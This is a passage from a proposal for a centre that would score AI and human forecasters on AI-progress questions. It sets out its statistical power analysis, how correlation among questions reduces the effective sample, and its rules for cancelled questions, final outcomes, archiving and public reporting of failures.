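Under the proposed rule, an entrant wins only if the whole 95% interval for its lead over each of the three references and every other entrant is above zero. Because one new model can affect many questions, the centre would average the leads within each quarter, then calculate the interval from the eight quarterly averages. With so few averages, the interval is about a fifth wider than the usual formula gives. If 40 entrants were no better than a reference, on average one would still beat it significantly by luck, so the centre would have to divide the 5% error rate by the number of entrants.

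Metaculus's spring 2026 contest between human Pros and bots had no clear winner. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the Pros' average lead was small and statistically insignificant. Metaculus warned that this "should not be confused with a tie". A centre should likewise publish the interval around the average difference, to show how large a difference the test could have missed.

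### What 240 questions could reveal

Eight quarters would produce 240 questions, but they wouldn't all be independent. Suppose that leads on capability questions in the same quarter have a correlation of 0.3, and that the correlation is 0.1 within each of the other two groups. These are guesses, which the centre should replace with measurements as results come in. Correlations of this size raise the variance of the average lead by a factor of 3.7 for capability questions and 1.9 for each of the other groups, or 2.5 overall, so the 240 questions would measure the average lead about as precisely as 96 independent ones.

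A general speed-up in AI could also affect every group for the whole two years. If all the remaining pairs of questions had a correlation of just 0.02, the test would provide only as much information as 34 independent questions.

To find what such a test could detect, let *q* be the true probability, *p* the entrant's forecast and *b* the reference's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the variance of the entrant's lead in Brier score is

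4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

If the entrant is exactly right and the true probability is 50%, the expected lead and the variance both equal the square of the gap between the two forecasts. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the gap must then be at least 2.8/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent questions.

| Assumption | Independent questions | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
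| All questions independent | 240 | 18 points |
| Correlation within groups each quarter | 96 | 29 points |
| A weak correlation between all other questions too | 34 | 48 points |

In the middle case, the reference forecast would have to be about 79% or 21% whenever the true probability was 50%. A two-year test could therefore identify very poor forecasters but couldn't rank good ones.

Detecting a lead as large as 0.05 at even odds takes about 124 forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 56 independent forecasts are enough, but they use a less strict one-sided test and assume a gap of 15 points. At even odds, a gap of that size gives an entrant who is exactly right a lead of only 0.0225, and a lead of 0.05 takes a gap of 22 points. In their leaderboard, which is still a simulation, the three best AI systems had small leads over the market after about 350 forecasts each, but none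 of the leads was significant.

Adding more questions about the same models would hardly help. If the correlation between questions is 0.3, ten capability questions provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 3.3. Running the test for four years instead of two would double the number of independent questions in the middle case and reduce the smallest detectable gap to 20 points. The centre should therefore treat the first two years as the start of a longer series.

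### Cancelled questions, archives and failures

Before opening the forecasts, judges would decide whether to cancel a question. They could cancel it only if both its source and a substitute named in advance had failed, and the cancellation would apply to every entrant. The question would remain in the public record with the reason for its cancellation, much as Bright Line Watch keeps its annulled questions visible. Under a new rule, the centre would also calculate the ranking with the cancelled question counted as a "yes" and then as a "no", and would declare no winner if either answer changed the winner.

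Outcomes would become final 30 days after the quarter ended. Without such a date, a score can change long after people have drawn conclusions from it. Epoch AI first published an outcome of 66.3% for OSWorld, the test of everyday computer use in the AI Digest survey, and later raised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The centre would publish later corrections beside the original result but would not change the ranking.

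The archive would hold the questions, copies of the sources, the forecasts, the code and the stored AI models, along with the news those models received and every answer they gave. Two institutions would each keep a full copy. Once a year, someone outside the centre would rerun one quarter's test from the archive and compare the scores with the originals, using a command like the one floatCSEP has for repeating an experiment. The centre would release each quarter's forecasts as soon as the outcomes were final.

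The centre would keep running the code of anyone who withdrew, and would fill in a person's missing answers with the "no change" forecast, so that entrants couldn't erase a bad record by leaving. Metaculus discourages skipping questions by ranking bots on their total score. In spring 2026, one bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it came 41st because it had answered only 51 questions.

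The centre would have to publish its own failures, including late runs, lost files and badly worded questions. Serafini and colleagues did part of this for CSEP by listing how many days were missing from each model's record. An AI centre should go further and report each failure in the quarter it happens, before anyone knows whether it will affect the ranking.
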